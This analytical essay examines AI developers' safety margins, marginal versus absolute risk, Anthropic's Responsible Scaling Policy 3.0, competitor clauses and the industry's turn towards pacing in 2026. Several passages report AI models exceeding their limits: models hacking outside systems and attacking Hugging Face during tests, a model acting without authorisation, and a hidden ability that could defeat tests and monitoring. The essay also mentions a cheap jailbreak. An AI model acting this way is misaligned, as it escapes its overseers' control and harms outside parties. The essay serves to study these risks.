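A reader cannot convert Anthropic's verbal grades into a safety margin. Mowshowitz doubts that "low" and "very low" have strict definitions, and reasonable people could interpret them very differently. For unknown pervasive misalignment, one reader might put the chance that it exists at 5 per cent, the chance that it would lead to a catastrophe if nobody intervened at 10 per cent, and the chance of prevention at 60 per cent. The risk is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 1 in 500, which is 20 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. Another reader could just as fairly choose 0.1 per cent, 1 per cent and 80 per cent, which gives 1 in 500,000, or one-fiftieth of the limit.

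The single-failure criterion from nuclear engineering is a better way to judge the argument because it does not need these numbers. An argument meets the criterion if its conclusion would still hold if any one of its supporting claims were false. If Anthropic's experience with earlier models were a poor guide, its alignment tests and monitoring would still provide some reassurance. But if Claim 1 were false, the same hidden ability could defeat both the tests and the monitoring and make past experience misleading. The argument therefore has some margin against most single errors, but very little against an error in Claim 1, the most important one.

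This evidence was probably enough for the models of July 2026, because several kinds of test indicate that they were weak at acting covertly, and their worst known behaviour was easy to recognise once someone looked. It would not be enough for a model that could hide its reasoning well. Anthropic said something similar in April, when it admitted that its errors with Mythos Preview reflected a standard of rigour too low for more capable models.

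A developer can increase its safety margin by relying more on controls that work regardless of the model's intentions. AISI concluded from its own test that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits. It now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and it is building monitoring that can block actions as they happen. A connection that let Mythos 5 download tools but not post or send anything would have protected the maintainer whether the model was malicious, careless or convinced that the situation wasn't real.

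## Whether competition justifies a smaller margin

Controls that work regardless of a model's intentions take time and money, and a developer that builds them may fall behind competitors that don't. Some companies have therefore reserved the right to accept a smaller safety margin if their competitors do. Their case relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already pose.

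### Marginal and absolute risk

A model's marginal risk is a difference:

marginal risk = risk with the model available − risk without it

An AI system's absolute risk includes all the harm people could do with it, even if they could have got the same help elsewhere. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent has a high absolute risk. If three free models already give the same explanation, its marginal risk is close to zero, because an attacker can use one of those instead.

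Marginal risk is a poor guide to whether the total risk is acceptable, though it is a sensible way to decide whether a particular safeguard is worth having. For example, a filter that blocks questions whose answers are in any university library inconveniences chemistry students without protecting anyone.

Suppose a regulator would accept a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack, and ten developers each release a model that adds 1 in 20,000. Each developer can say that its model uses only half the limit, but together the models add 1 in 2,000, five times the limit.

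This assumes that each model helps different attackers. If the same attackers could use any of them, the first model might raise the chance of an attack to 1 in 100, and the other nine might add nothing because attackers already have the help they need. Each developer could then truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not reduce the risk, even though the total risk would be 100 times the limit and would fall only if all ten developers withdrew their models.

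The baseline also rises with every release. If each new model is allowed to add 10 per cent to the existing risk, the risk could reach 2.6 times its original level after ten models and 6.7 times after twenty.

Marginal reasoning applies even less well to misalignment than to misuse. An attacker who is denied one model can use another, but if a model escapes its developer's control, the damage it does is in addition to any done by competitors' models. A developer that stops deploying therefore removes its own share of the risk.

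### Anthropic's argument for version 3.0

A developer might still carry on if it thought that stopping would make its competitors more dangerous. Anthropic used this argument in February 2026 to justify version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's own explanation and GovAI's analysis suggest the following steps:

1. The total risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do.
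2. Some protections cost so much that a developer that adopted them alone would fall behind.
3. Less careful developers could then take the lead, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.
4. Stopping alone could therefore leave the world no safer, or even less safe.
5. So a developer should recommend the most demanding protections to the whole industry, not promise to adopt them whatever its competitors do.

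Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would solve this problem. When a model reached one, the company would use its evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act too. Anthropic admits that this mostly failed. Its test results were too ambiguous to make a strong public case, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly protections or a pause.

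The first step is plainly true. The fourth is much less certain, because it depends on how competitors react. In this invented example, a careful developer is ahead of a less careful one:

| What happens | Annual risk from the careful developer | Annual risk from its competitor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careful developer stays ahead | 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 in 1,000 | 3.5 in 1,000 |
| It stops, and the competitor takes the lead | None | 5 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 |
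| It stays ahead, and the competitor cuts corners to catch up | 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 | 6 in 1,000 |

Stopping makes things worse if the careful developer's lead has no effect on its competitor's behaviour, but better if the lead makes the competitor rush. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so the last row of the table is a real possibility. Even the best total in the table is 35 times a limit of 1 in 10,000, so the argument can show that carrying on is less bad than stopping, but not that the risk is acceptable.

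### What Anthropic gave up and what it added

The biggest loss was the promise to pause. Anthropic removed language that had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless protections kept the risk acceptable.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate protections not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No promise to pause |
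| Protections set out in advance | For two levels beyond current capabilities | For the next level only |
| Roughly RAND level 4 security | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation to the industry |
| Automated AI research | A written case that Anthropic had made the risk acceptable | A recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" |

Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, and references to cyber operations, from the policy. GovAI notes that the company gave no reason, and suggests Anthropic may no longer have expected these dangers to cause a catastrophe. The omission of cyber operations looked much worse by the autumn, when OpenAI had a model at its Critical level for hacking.

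Anthropic did not weaken its existing protections. It added the Risk Reports, which it promised to publish every three to six months, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. The reports must cover internal models that pose significant extra risk, and must explain why the company decided to proceed. Outside review is required only if a model passes a very high capability threshold and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report.

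These additions make a thin margin easier to see without widening it. Readers of a Risk Report can learn that the company considers industry-wide risk too high and has decided to proceed anyway. GovAI expects such a report to cause much less alarm than a pause would.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic's promises had always been conditional in principle. A footnote in the 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The policy's second version set a much lower bar, allowing Anthropic to weaken its protections if a competitor without equivalent protections had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

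GovAI explains that before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the company started from strong future protections and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker protections and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches could in theory lead to the same outcome, but a company will attract more criticism for announcing that it is lowering its standards than for never raising them.

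Another new commitment works in the opposite direction. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's protections are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a similar cost. This should help cheap improvements spread but would do little for expensive ones, such as security against a leading state.

When a decision to proceed relies partly on marginal risk, Anthropic also requires the Risk Report to be approved by its board of directors and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its public mission. This check is useful because someone other than the team that wants to release the model has to accept the comparison with competitors. But both bodies are part of the company's own governance, and neither represents the people a mistake would harm.

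Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, lets OpenAI lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

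The last two conditions are weaker than they look. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards let through 1 harmful attempt in 1,000 and a competitor's let through 1 in 10. OpenAI could let through 1 in 20, fifty times as many as before, and still be more protective than the competitor. It could also argue that the overall risk had hardly changed, because attackers would use the competitor's model anyway. The duty to acknowledge the change publicly is probably a more effective restraint, since customers and regulators could react.

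Google DeepMind took a similar position two months before OpenAI. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it described some protections as recommendations to the whole industry, and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

### Objections and replies

Competitor clauses can start a race to the bottom. If every developer may relax its safeguards to just above the level of the weakest, the least careful company effectively sets the standard for all. A developer can usually point to a weak competitor. FAR.AI, for example, jailbroke Grok 4.5 for $58. GovAI worries that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use version 3.0 of that framework as an excuse to weaken their own, without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

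Amodei replies that companies also copy good practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take more interest in it. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and several companies now use filters against biological weapons. But companies can copy a leader's weaker standard just as easily.

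Another objection is that companies seem to follow thresholds only when compliance is cheap. Anthropic kept the protections it had already built on its own at a reasonable cost, but turned those it expected to be prohibitively expensive into recommendations. A safety margin that can be dropped when it becomes expensive offers little protection. Aircraft designers have to meet a safety factor of 1.5 even though they would like to save the weight it adds.

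Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends the change on practical grounds. According to GovAI, he says the policy's biggest change is the move away from an implied promise to pause. He emphasises how much effort the existing protections took, and argues that RAND level 5 is not currently possible and that sufficient regulation looks unlikely. These are good reasons not to promise level 5 security by a particular date, but they don't show that a model that needs such security is safe without it.

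GovAI thinks Anthropic had three choices. It could have kept its promise to pause and done so, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate its marginal risk. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. GovAI at first disliked the rewrite but came to prefer the third choice, because it thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment nobody would keep. It also thought that a company so worried about collective action should campaign harder for regulation.

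This list leaves out a limited promise, such as a pause of up to three months whenever protections are not ready. A developer could keep such a promise and stay among the leaders, and it would have time to finish many of the protections. Anthropic took a similar step nine months later, without having promised to.

Regulators in aviation and nuclear power would not accept competition as a reason for a smaller safety margin. A manufacturer cannot get an unsafe aircraft certified by showing that a competitor's is worse, and a nuclear operator cannot get a licence by pointing to more dangerous reactors abroad. This supports Khlaaf and West's complaint that AI companies use an arms race to excuse weak standards. However, an aircraft maker knows that its competitors must meet the same rules, whereas AI developers have had no such assurance. The comparison therefore supports licensing AI models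 more than it supports expecting one company to stop alone.

Medical devices offer a closer parallel, and they show how a relative standard passes on the faults of whatever it uses for comparison. US regulators clear many devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In 1998 they cleared a surgical sling partly because it resembled an earlier one. The maker of the earlier sling withdrew it over safety problems the following year.

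### The turn towards pacing

By autumn 2026, the leading companies were asking for a slower race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those models but more capable could take over much of the internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Damage on that scale would meet the 2023 paper's definition of extreme harm.

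Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every leading company
- common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress within democracies
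- an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments, including China

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second step is harder for companies to take on their own, because some of the most useful agreements between them would be legally difficult without government support.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August. On 28 September, the company delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes its head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. This casts doubt on Anthropic's February argument, which assumed that competitors would press on if one company slowed.

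The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called the pact "morally binding", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

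The accord brought in Meta, which had refused to sign the European Code, but it gives a careful developer little assurance about the others, because a company that breaks a moral promise may face no penalty. The same day, as Basu recounts, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord refers vaguely to future laws, which leaves room for stricter rules.

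### What Anthropic paused in November

Anthropic went further on 30 November by announcing three delays, less than three weeks after it said it had met its threshold for AI research.

| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Later if Anthropic thinks it needs more time |
| General release of new advanced models | No fixed period | When the company has better internal systems for flagging harm |
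| Use of a new frontier model in research to improve later ones | 14 days after training | Automatically |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Lotz reports that Anthropic wanted the extra time mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) gives the condition for resuming general releases. That condition is too vague for an outsider to check, because Anthropic decides what counts as a better system.

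Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from training and running models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. But it continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

A six-week delay is a modest safety margin. At twice the normal pace of progress, close to what METR estimated for Anthropic, effective compute grows about 1.7-fold in six weeks, so the delay gives the company about as much time as a 1.7-fold capability buffer would. The buffer it adopted in 2023 was sixfold. Anthropic also aims to finish most of its planned security improvements by July 2027, so training could resume about half a year before they are in place. The company would need to finish the most important ones before resuming training, or extend the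 delay.

The 14-day wait is more of a trial run. In the same essay, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. If a company trained a new frontier model every 120 days and each one depended on help from the last, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12 per cent, and a 60- to 90-day wait by 50 to 75 per cent. Both delays would be smaller in practice because staff could keep working with older models.

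Amodei also wants governments to be able to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Such a power would be close to licensing, and the proposal addresses GovAI's complaint that Anthropic was not pushing hard enough for regulation. A rule that applied to every developer would remove most of the case for a smaller margin, at least within the countries that adopted it.

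A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposals in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who wrote the proposals, as saying that progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". That puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the 2023 rule does. Deutscher adds that OpenAI had taken a step similar to Anthropic's delay with its own next flagship model. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it comical that the head of a leading AI company would complain about how fast AI is progressing.

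### How much time the companies can afford

The events of autumn 2026 suggest that slowing down harms a developer less than Anthropic had feared in February. Two leading companies delayed models within months of each other. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on news of its delay. One day's share price proves little about the long-term effect, and investors may have expected the company to make up the lost time. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that slowing down necessarily ruins a developer's position.

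The size of a developer's lead limits how long it can wait without losing first place. In defending the delay, Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous essay published the day before the announcement, argues that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then spend its lead on alignment research. The essay predicts that the lead will be less than a month by then. If so, Anthropic would be relying on a safety margin that its competitors could eliminate by catching up.

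Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic needs to lead. Amodei accepts that a company in second place can still set a good example, though a less forceful one. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's example makes others race both to build superintelligence and to match its safety practices. In his view the second effect doesn't make up for the first, because he considers those practices "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the third row of the earlier table describes the industry better than the first.

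Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction. But he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

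They disagree mainly about how long alignment research will take. If another year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, American companies under common rules might manage to wait, especially if export controls slow China down. If it takes many years, any margin American companies keep by themselves will run out before the research is finished.
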